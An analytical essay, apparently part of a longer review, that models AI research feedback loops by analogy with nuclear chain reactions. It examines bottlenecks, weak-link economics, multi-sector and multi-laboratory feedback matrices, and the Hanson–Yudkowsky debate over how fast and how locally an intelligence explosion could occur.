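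Trammell raises several points against his own argument. Each copy can become a better researcher, with better judgement about what to try, and this could happen much faster than it does in people. AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competing companies, and some economic models suggest that preventing such departures would speed up progress a great deal. Although today's copies are much less varied than a human team, neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, so AI teams may eventually become more varied than human ones. Better judgement is the most serious of these objections, because it would speed up research without adding researchers to coordinate.

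### Ability at improving algorithms, and ability at everything else

In a nuclear pile, the same fissions release both the energy and the neutrons that continue the reaction, so power grows with the chain reaction. With AI, the ability that drives the feedback loop may differ from the abilities that matter to everyone else.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad ability, which raises economic output. Only narrow ability feeds back into AI research. If that feedback is strong enough, algorithms can keep improving faster and faster while broad ability does not accelerate.

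Whether broad ability also accelerates depends on how much of each improvement in algorithms carries over to it. Suppose total feedback strength is 1.2, above the threshold of one. If each 1 percent improvement in algorithms also reduces the carry-over by 0.3 percent, the figure for broad ability is 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9, so broad ability keeps growing but at a falling rate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this could happen if suitable training data for broad abilities ran short.

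They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI improves most easily where it can check its own results quickly and with few resources, as in software, games and mathematics. They describe a possible world in which old mathematical puzzles are solved and computational chemistry produces new materials, but messier fields progress slowly.

An experiment by Jaffe and Sherburn gives this some support. They hid the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts had been able to see the scoring method.

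Even the narrow loop may not be uniform. If AI can improve only some of the algorithms used in training, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls only from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency slightly less than doubles, and improving the same process further adds almost nothing.

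But a narrow acceleration might not stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system built to optimise benchmarks could discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning after release. Those algorithms could quickly spread the gains to other kinds of work.

### The case for a single number

People still use the uniform model despite these objections, partly because it is practical. In their data analysis, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing power into one measure of research effort. They admit that nobody knows how these inputs combine, but the simplification lets them use past data on human researchers to estimate what would happen with AI researchers, about whom there is little direct evidence. A model with a separate term for every kind of researcher and task would require guessing many more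 numbers.

Copies of an AI may also be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell notes that a new copy can start with the same knowledge and context as the others, and that copies can exchange code and experiment logs without years of education. He thinks switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. A λ measured on human teams could therefore be too low for AI.

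Defenders can also call the model a lower bound, as Ord does, because it leaves out cleverer researchers. That holds only if the extra researchers are as useful as the model assumes. If there are too many to coordinate, or if they all make the same mistakes, the model overstates progress, and it is unclear whether this error is larger than the one from leaving out cleverer researchers. To measure the effect of coordination problems, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

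## Bottlenecks and limits that weaken the feedback

A chain reaction can stop in several ways. A control rod lowers k by absorbing neutrons. In most power reactors heat lowers k too, because hot uranium-238 captures more neutrons and warm water expands and slows down fewer of them. Over several years the uranium-235 runs low. In a bomb, the reaction ends when the core flies apart.

These limits can act early or late. Some research reactors can safely go prompt critical for a moment, because the fuel heats up and brings k back below one within a fraction of a second. The Nagasaki bomb's reaction also limited itself, but only after releasing enough energy to do enormous damage, as much as some 20,000 tons of TNT.

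AI research has rough counterparts to some of these brakes. Political opposition resembles a control rod because it restrains the process from outside. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The fuel corresponds to undiscovered improvements, which β and Burtsev's finite runway describe in different ways.

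The AI research loop creates a scarcity that is the counterpart of heat in a reactor. As AI labour becomes abundant, research depends more and more on whatever has not multiplied with it, such as human judgement or computing power for experiments, so the loop's success weakens the feedback. Success can also strengthen the feedback. Successful AI can attract money for more chips, much as boiling cooling water raised k in the Chernobyl reactor.

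### The slow tenth of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 90 days of the work. If AI does that work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, a 5.3-fold gain. At a hundred times faster it takes 10.9 days, and even at infinite speed it takes 10. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) applies the same arithmetic to the parts of an algorithm. To get beyond a tenfold gain, AI has to shorten the remaining 10 days of work. Halving them to 5 raises the ceiling to twentyfold.

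This rule assumes that extra work on the fast steps cannot make up for the slow one. A more general formula lets the degree of substitution vary. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

F = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is effective research effort, K is computing power for experiments, L is labour by people or AI, γ is the weight on computing power, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). The table shows how effort changes when labour grows and computing power does not, with γ at one half.

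| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

When σ is below one, the inputs are complements, and effort has a ceiling of (1/γ)^(σ/(1 − σ)). The tenfold rule is the case where σ is 0.5 and γ is 0.1. When σ is one or more, effort can grow without limit, although if σ is exactly one and γ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour yields only a tenfold increase in effort. With the same γ of 0.5, the ceiling is 2 at σ = 0.5 but 512 at σ = 0.9, so evidence that the inputs are complements does not show that the limit is near.

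The loop weakens before effort reaches its ceiling. At the starting point in the table, 1 percent more AI labour adds half a percent to research effort, so r must exceed 2 for acceleration. After labour has grown tenfold, a further 1 percent adds only 0.09 percent if σ is 0.5, and r must exceed 11. If σ is 0.9, it still adds 0.44 percent, and an r of 2.3 is enough.

The ceiling applies to research effort, not to technology, which would go on improving as it does with a fixed human staff.

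### Weak links in the economy

Economists developed this argument for whole economies before anyone applied it to AI laboratories. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds on a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In Jones and Tonetti's summary, the earlier paper found that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth, but that growth can still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. The 2017 paper assumed that machines and people never get better at any given task. Jones and Tonetti let both improve, and in their model new ideas also determine how fast automation spreads.

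Jones and Tonetti call the tasks "weak links" because every one is essential. Total output stays finite even if the output of most tasks is infinite. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, based partly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Those studies mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper bound on σ.

They also point to computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. Their model predicts this when σ is below one, because an input that becomes abundant then earns a smaller share of the total.

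Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP, so if AI became infinitely productive at everything software now does, GDP would rise by only about 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by less at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP. In that case, GDP would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, rise by half at 0.5, and more than triple at 0.75.

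These calculations keep the set of automated tasks fixed. When automation can spread, the results depend on how fast machines improve. If they improve at the rate typical of American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above their old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In this model, weak links delay an explosion but prevent it only if they are permanent.

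Jones and Tonetti describe the numbers as preliminary. They asked ChatGPT which tasks were automated and when, which they admit is a "heroic measurement".

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Someone can accept the arithmetic of weak links and still expect rapid growth if they think AI will remove the links quickly.

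Weak links also don't protect against every danger. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that large economic gains require AI to automate the vast majority of weak links, but that damaging a single link can do great harm. Someone could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory with an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering.

### Weak links in research

The σ of 0.3 comes from an economy that includes kindergartens and building sites, so it is weak evidence about a software laboratory. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* applies the same reasoning to research on a fixed budget. In his main example, people account for two thirds of spending, machines and other inputs for one third, and σ is 0.5. If the machines became infinitely productive at what they already do, research would progress 2.25 times as fast. If they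 also took over a quarter of the human tasks, it would progress 4 times as fast, and if they took over nine tenths, 225 times.

The last figure is higher than the tenfold rule would suggest because it assumes that the laboratory shifts its whole budget to the remaining human tasks. Those tasks made up a fifteenth of the original budget, so the gain would be fifteenfold if staffing stayed the same. With the whole budget, the laboratory can employ 15 times as many people on them, which multiplies the gain by 15 again, to 225. That requires enough equally good people at the same wage, and work that so many people can do in parallel. A leading AI laboratory might find neither, so the gain it could achieve quickly may be closer to 15 than to 225.

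In the same example, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks before a tenfold acceleration is possible, however good it is at them. If it takes over 60 percent, machines would have to become roughly 100 times as productive to reach that acceleration, and at 80 percent, about 10 times. Up to a point, therefore, doing more kinds of tasks matters more than doing the same tasks better. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By this calculation, such AI could not produce a tenfold acceleration in any field where more than half of the human tasks must be done outside a computer.

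The evidence for a σ of 0.5 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The median σ was about 0.5, and σ appeared to be below one in every field. But the study compared teams with different people, not with different machines.

Jones, an economist, notes that his computer takes a minute to do regression arithmetic that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. But he writes that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously where thinking makes up nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics or software design. AI research is partly software design, but its ideas also have to work in experiments that use a lot of computing power. The strength of this bottleneck depends on the extent to which better thinking can replace experiments.

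### Researchers and experiments at four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed each laboratory tried to get its research done at the lowest cost. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of computing. If a laboratory responds by using four times as much computing power per researcher, σ is 2. If it uses only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5. They estimated σ in two ways from 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, and got opposite answers.

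The first version treats computing power itself as the input. It gives a σ of 2.58, which means a doubling of relative pay goes with a sixfold rise in computing power per employee. Computing power and labour would then be strong substitutes.

The second version instead counts experiments near the frontier, dividing the computing power available for research by the amount used to train the laboratory's largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more computing power. The estimated σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour cannot replace experiments at all.

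The two answers differ because a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to pay, while an experiment at the frontier became more expensive. Frontier models grew so quickly that the cheaper computation did not offset their size. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computation, as they would if it could replace labour. But spending a growing share on frontier experiments as they become more expensive suggests that the laboratories could not do without them.

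The choice between these versions changes the threshold for an explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above one, r must exceed one, as in the simple model. If σ is exactly one, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is one half. If σ is below one, lasting acceleration requires a negative β, meaning that progress makes further progress easier. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI. These conditions describe the long run, so a loop with σ just below one could still accelerate through many doublings before it ran short of computing power.

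The data cannot settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends entirely on how the number of employees changed with relative prices.

The one-third figure is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. They call the 2025 findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu do give one reason to doubt their first estimate, which is that if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. But this doesn't make their second estimate reliable.

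### Getting more from each experiment

People who doubt the bottleneck reply that better researchers need fewer experiments because they can choose more promising ideas, design each test more carefully, and try ideas on small models first. Jaffe and Sherburn's results give this some support, since the strongest AI model in their study needed less than half the computing time that human experts needed.

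Whitfill and Wu include experiments on small models in their second version. If results from models a thousandth the size of frontier models carry over reliably, the laboratory can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. But this is a one-time gain that doesn't change σ or the threshold. To keep relieving the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict results for large ones.

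Some improvements may not show up in small models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others estimated that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. A laboratory that relied on small experiments could miss much of what matters at the frontier.

Better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Suppose a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs then double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the threshold returns to r = 1. Whitfill and Wu's second version excludes this possibility because more efficient algorithms go into larger effective training runs, so a frontier experiment still takes the same fraction of the laboratory's computing power. A laboratory could avoid this limit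 by keeping its test models at a fixed level of ability and running more of them as each needed less computing power. That would work only as long as those models remained a good guide to stronger ones.

### Growth spurts

Feedback also weakens in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect when AI can improve only some of the algorithms used in training. Their model has two necessary processes:

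1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and A is their combined efficiency. Each reciprocal is the amount of computing power required, so the equation adds the amounts for the two processes. AI improves only A₂.

Suppose A₁ is 10 and A₂ starts at 1. The second process then uses 91 percent of the resources, and improving it by 1 percent raises overall efficiency by 0.91 percent. When A₂ reaches 10, the same improvement raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent, and at 100 by only 0.09 percent. Overall efficiency starts at 0.91 and can never exceed 10, however much the second process improves.

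Acceleration ends long before that. Let β be 0.5 for the second process, and suppose each 1 percent rise in overall efficiency improves AI enough to speed up research on that process by 0.8 percent. Under the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, overall growth then accelerates only until A₂ reaches 2. By that point A has risen 1.8-fold, and it rises a further sixfold while its growth rate declines.

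During the spurt, the growth rate alone would not distinguish this process from the start of an explosion. It would help to know which parts of the training process AI was improving and what share of the cost they still made up. Some parts have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, further work can at most double its efficiency. Because some results are easier to check than others, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making models run faster than with designing new architectures. If AI later learned to improve the other process too, another spurt could follow.

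### Whether every process hits a limit

Thorstad makes the most general case that growth will slow. He is sceptical of the "singularity hypothesis", the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks its defenders need unusually strong evidence because they assume very fast growth will continue through many rounds of improvement. He expects ideas to become harder to find and bottlenecks to appear. Chips are also approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather prediction.

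Thorstad's clearest warning against extrapolation is world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 implied that the population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example counts heavily against treating a model's infinity as a forecast. On that projection, though, someone in 1900 who reasoned that population growth must eventually stop would have been right but would have missed a sevenfold increase.

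Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not met their burden of proof. He doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible, and he accepts that early improvements may come quickly. Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites the falling productivity of chip research, but Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips imply an r far above the simple model's threshold.

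In Yudkowsky and Soares's dialogue, Salviati makes the opposite reply, that the limit may be very high. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI is safe merely because a limit exists. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level thought on far less power than a data centre uses. But we can't tell from the brain how much research it would take to match that efficiency in a machine.

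Estimates of the limit are also extremely uncertain. Forethought's range for the possible gain in software efficiency spans ten orders of magnitude. Even the low end would allow a huge change, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress long before software reached its limit.

### Evidence that would place the limit

Direct experiments could help measure σ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Using AI agents instead of people would make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for laboratories to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, that would suggest σ is well below one.

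Growth figures for the whole economy would probably reveal a permanent bottleneck too late. When Jones and Tonetti base their model on American business as a whole, a future in which people always do 3 percent of tasks is indistinguishable for the next 75 years from one with full automation. A record of individual tasks would be more useful, especially if it showed which tasks still needed people and what share of the total time those tasks took as everything else sped up.

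Spending inside laboratories could also help show whether σ is below one. If it is, and AI keeps doing the same tasks, AI's share of research spending should fall as its labour becomes more abundant, as happened with computers in the wider economy. So far, AI's share of one important resource has risen. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But AI was also taking on new tasks then, which would raise its share even if σ were low. A fall in the share after AI had stopped taking on new tasks would be much stronger evidence of a bottleneck.

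## Whether the loop runs in one laboratory or the whole economy

When an engineer calculates k for a single pile, neutrons that escape through the surface count as lost. But if a second pile is nearby, some of the escaping neutrons cause fissions there, and some of the neutrons from those fissions come back. Two piles that are each subcritical can therefore be supercritical together, and someone who measured only one of them would reach the wrong conclusion about the pair.

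AI research has the same problem. A better model helps the laboratory that built it, but it can also help rival laboratories, chip designers and the economy that pays for more chips. An estimate of the feedback inside one laboratory leaves out the effects outside it.

### People and ideas

The longest record of such a loop is world population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled it over the past million years with two assumptions. The first is that a larger population contains more people lucky or clever enough to invent something, so technology advances faster. The second is that better technology feeds more people, so population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which population stops rising. If land accounts for a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, each doubling of technology lets the same land support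 eight times as many people.

The model predicts that the population growth rate is proportional to population, and until recently the data fitted this well. Growth rose from about 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC to 0.25 percent around 1500 and 2 percent in the 1960s. Annual growth increased by roughly half a percentage point for each extra billion people. Growth of this kind is singular, meaning that population would become infinite in a finite time. The 1960 model that Thorstad cites as a warning extrapolated the same pattern to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026, a date presumably chosen as a joke.

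Kremer's fuller model explains why that didn't happen. Human populations can grow only so fast, and once technology advanced faster than that, incomes rose. At high incomes people have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. Population growth had fallen to 1.8 percent by the 1980s, below the 2.3 percent the old pattern would have given.

In the terms used for AI research, the threshold for accelerating growth depended on whether technology increased the population. While each doubling of technology led to eight times as many potential inventors, growth accelerated if r, the returns to research, was above one third. Once population stopped rising with technology, no value of r was enough. Kremer's rough figures for the modern period imply a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, and so an r of 2. That would be well above the threshold if technology still increased the population,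 but without that link it gives only steady growth, at twice the rate of population growth. Counting researchers instead of people would give a much lower r, because the number of researchers has grown far faster than the population.

Kremer also shows that the boundary of the loop depends on communication. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it can use technology invented elsewhere, so its own population is a poor guide to its level of technology. Among societies that had no contact with one another, those with more land, and so more people at the start, advanced faster.

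In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) uses this history to explain why growth accelerated for ten thousand years and then held steady in the richest countries for the past 150. Labour, capital and technology all once increased as output rose, but labour stopped doing so. AI that can replace workers would restore the link between output and labour, because an economy could use its extra output to make more AI. This loop need not include research. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would have a dramatic effect by itself.

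### Looking for the loop in national accounts

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of such a loop in American economic data. His model combines a fixed quantity of labour with information capital, such as computers and software, which the economy can keep producing. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent and growth accelerates. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth becomes extremely high after about 70 years. Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that the rate of innovation never changes in this simulation, and that growth accelerates only because capital gradually replaces labour.

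Nordhaus derived six tests from the model. Two were weakly positive, because capital was earning a rising share of income and information capital was a rising share of all capital. The other four, including the test for rising productivity growth, were negative or ambiguous. Extrapolating the two positive trends, he estimated that growth above 20 percent a year, the threshold he used for the singularity, was roughly a century or more away.

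The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates this exercise every month in *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). It kept three of Nordhaus's tests. It dropped σ and unmeasured productivity because both are hard to track, and the ratio of capital to output because an explosion could push it either way. It added indicators of its own, such as interest rates and electricity generation, and now follows 12 in total. In May 2026, according to the Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), seven showed no evidence of an approaching transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. By July, six showed no evidence, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence.

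The two strong indicators are weaker than their ratings suggest. Capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets have both been rising for a long time. The Lab compares recent values with their 2010 levels, so a long-running trend can get a high rating just by continuing.

As one indicator of whether machines are starting to reproduce themselves, the Lab calculates the share of each dollar spent on electronics that ultimately goes to capital instead of labour, counting the whole supply chain. A share of 100 percent would mean that electronics production had become a complete self-replicating loop. So far the share is flat or slightly falling. That is evidence against an economy-wide loop today, but it is little evidence either way about a loop confined to AI software, which might accelerate for some time before it affected national accounts.

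### Software, chips and factories

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) identify three feedback loops in the AI industry. In the first, AI improves AI software. In the second, it designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots build more chips, doing everything from mining the raw materials to running the factories. They expect AI to take over the work in that order, with each loop still running when the next begins.

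| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a new model | 50% | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 75% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | 80% | 90% | 10⁵-fold |

The last column measures effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. The percentages are very rough judgements that leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

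Including more of the economy in the loop makes acceleration more likely but slower to begin. The production loop is the most likely to accelerate because it needs little from research. If robots can build everything required to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which new ones are built, so growth is already exponential. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become harder to extract. But each round of growth requires new factories, which take time to build.

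These delays could shrink. Fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total brain tissue, within days. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill take this as a sign that physical replication need not take years. In their rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the other loops before anyone notices a slowdown. In a bumpier scenario, software progress slows after about a thousandfold improvement, and further acceleration has to wait for chips and factories.

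### Sectors that feed one another

Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate alone may accelerate in combination. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive the condition for this in a 2026 model (National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35155). In the model, better technology in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive (super-exponential) when these two kinds of feedback are together strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

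Suppose there are two sectors, software and chips, and the supply of AI labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip speed. An improvement in either sector then provides more AI researchers for both.

- **Software.** AI does all the research and r is 0.8, so 1 percent more AI labour eventually makes software 0.8 percent better.
- **Chips.** Here r is 5, about its historical value, but AI does only a tenth of the research. One percent more AI labour eventually makes chips 0.5 percent better.

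If only software improves, 1 percent more AI labour leads to a further gain of 0.8 percent, then 0.64 percent, and the gains fade. If only chips improve, the gains fade faster, to 0.5 and then 0.25 percent. When both improve, 1 percent more AI labour improves software by 0.8 percent and chips by 0.5 percent, which together add 1.3 percent more AI labour. The next two rounds add 1.69 and 2.2 percent.

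With more sectors, it helps to arrange the effects in a matrix, with a row for each sector that benefits and a column for each source of the benefit:

| | From 1% better software | From 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in software | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Gain in chips | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Wherever the first improvement occurs, the gains in the two sectors settle into fixed proportions after repeated rounds, and each further round multiplies both by the same factor. This factor is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, and growth is explosive if it exceeds one. Here it is 1.3, the sum of the two loops' strengths, because both sectors draw on the same pool of AI labour. Weaker links between the sectors would lower it, but never below 0.8, the strength of the software loop alone.

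Because returns to chip research have been so high, AI would have to do only 4 percent of it to bring this pair to the threshold. The historical r may overstate the effect, since it reflects more equipment and experiments as well as more thinking. If r were half as large, AI would have to do 8 percent.

The economic loop also adds to the total. If extra AI labour raises output and some of that output buys more chips, the supply of AI labour grows again. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the condition for explosive growth as each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returning more than a dollar in output. That is a little loose, because any profitable investment returns more than it cost. Explosive growth needs increasing returns, meaning that doubling every input the economy can make more of, including AI, more than doubles output.

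Small amounts of automation can therefore have large effects in this kind of model. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calibrated their model to trends in AI progress and simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth became infinite within six years. They put the threshold for explosive growth at about 13 percent of tasks automated.

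The 13 percent figure assumes that tasks combine in the Cobb-Douglas form, in which σ is exactly one and total effort has no ceiling. With 13 percent of tasks automated, a millionfold increase in AI labour raises total effort sixfold, and each further 1 percent increase in AI labour still raises total effort by 0.13 percent.

Bottlenecks change this a great deal. If σ is 0.5 and all tasks are equally important, the same millionfold increase raises total effort by only 15 percent. At first, a 1 percent increase raises total effort by 0.13 percent, but after a tenfold increase, a further 1 percent raises it by only 0.015 percent. An economy could therefore cross the threshold and soon drop back below it.

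To stay above the threshold, AI would have to keep taking over new tasks. In this example, keeping the effect at 0.13 percent requires the automated share to rise from 13 to 32 percent by the time AI labour has grown tenfold, and to 60 percent by the time it has grown a hundredfold. With a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for weak links, those shares would be 43 and 79 percent. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The speed at which AI learns to do the remaining 87 percent of tasks is therefore more informative than the 13 percent threshold.

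### Laboratories that learn from one another

Burtsev applies the same mathematics to laboratories. In his single-laboratory model, the effects of a small improvement grow if the reproduction number is above one. For several laboratories, he builds a matrix from each laboratory's own number and how much it gains from the others' advances. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue is the reproduction number of the whole network, and it can be above one even when every laboratory's own number is below one.

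Suppose there are three laboratories, and a 1 percent gain in research ability at one of them leads to a further gain of 0.7 percent at the same laboratory and 0.2 percent at each of the others. In isolation, each laboratory's gains fade. When all three gain 1 percent, each then gains 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.1 percent, and the gains grow. If one laboratory stops exchanging ideas, the other two each gain only 0.9 percent, and the gains fade. A laboratory that studied only the effect of its own AI on its own research would measure 0.7 percent in both cases.

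Burtsev compares three imaginary arrangements of AI development. The table gives the time until the first laboratory or bloc reaches AGI and ASI.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Feedback delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

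The open ecosystem moves from AGI to ASI in less than half the time the leading closed laboratory takes, even though everyone in the ecosystem starts below the threshold and the laboratory starts exactly at it. It does so despite a fifth less research effort and a longer delay. Global competition reaches AGI first because it involves the most research effort, then falls behind because advances pass more slowly between rival blocs.

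This comparison shows that sharing can outweigh effort, but not that it would in practice. Burtsev chose all the values for illustration, including the strong transfer that makes the open ecosystem so fast. The three cases also differ in several ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of openness.

### One project or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about the boundary of the loop as well as its speed. Their 2008 debate continued in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to it in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a summary of Yudkowsky's position, in which he expected a "fast, local increase in capability". Within weeks or hours, this would produce an AI far smarter than anything else around, able to deliver quickly what would take humans decades. The increase would be local because the AI could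 improve itself without trading with anyone.

Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his view, many people improve many technologies, and each technology makes others possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. The world changes over decades, with no single moment when it happens. In *Dreams of Autarky*, reprinted in Yudkowsky and Hanson's collection, Hanson argued that people underestimate how much any group depends on the rest of the economy. A project that tried to improve every part of its AI alone would give up the benefits of everyone else's work.

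In these models' terms, Hanson's world has weak loops inside each project and strong links between projects. Growth in such a world can still be explosive: the simulation that reached infinity in six years models a whole economy, and Burtsev's fastest move from AGI to ASI occurs in his most open network. Anyone who accepts Hanson's view of where growth happens still needs a separate argument that it will be slow.

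Yudkowsky's view requires a loop strong enough to accelerate inside one project. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give roughly even odds that software alone could do this, and they think power could then become concentrated in a single company. An intelligence explosion that needed factories would spread power across many firms and countries. All three give Yudkowsky less support on speed. They consider a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and new models take months to train.

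Kremer's history contains both patterns. A country's own population mattered little where ideas could travel, but larger societies pulled ahead where ideas could not. For AI, much depends on how long rivals take to copy an advance compared with how long the leader takes to make the next one. Suppose rivals are always three months behind. If AI doubles in efficiency every year, the leader's AI is about 19 percent more efficient than theirs. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader's AI is 90 times as efficient. A loop that runs through the whole industry could therefore still leave one project far ahead, even if that project keeps its secrets no longer than laboratories do when progress is slower.

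## Thresholds in capability, and thresholds made by the choice of scale

The phrase "critical mass of intelligence" can refer to two different thresholds. The first is a threshold in the strength of feedback, as when r, the returns to research, rises above 1. The second is a level of ability, between weak and strong AI, at which something new becomes possible. Either can exist without the other. An AI might become able to run a whole company and still contribute nothing to AI research. Laboratories might also gradually hand research over to AI until the loop sustained itself, without any model doing anything strikingly new at that point.

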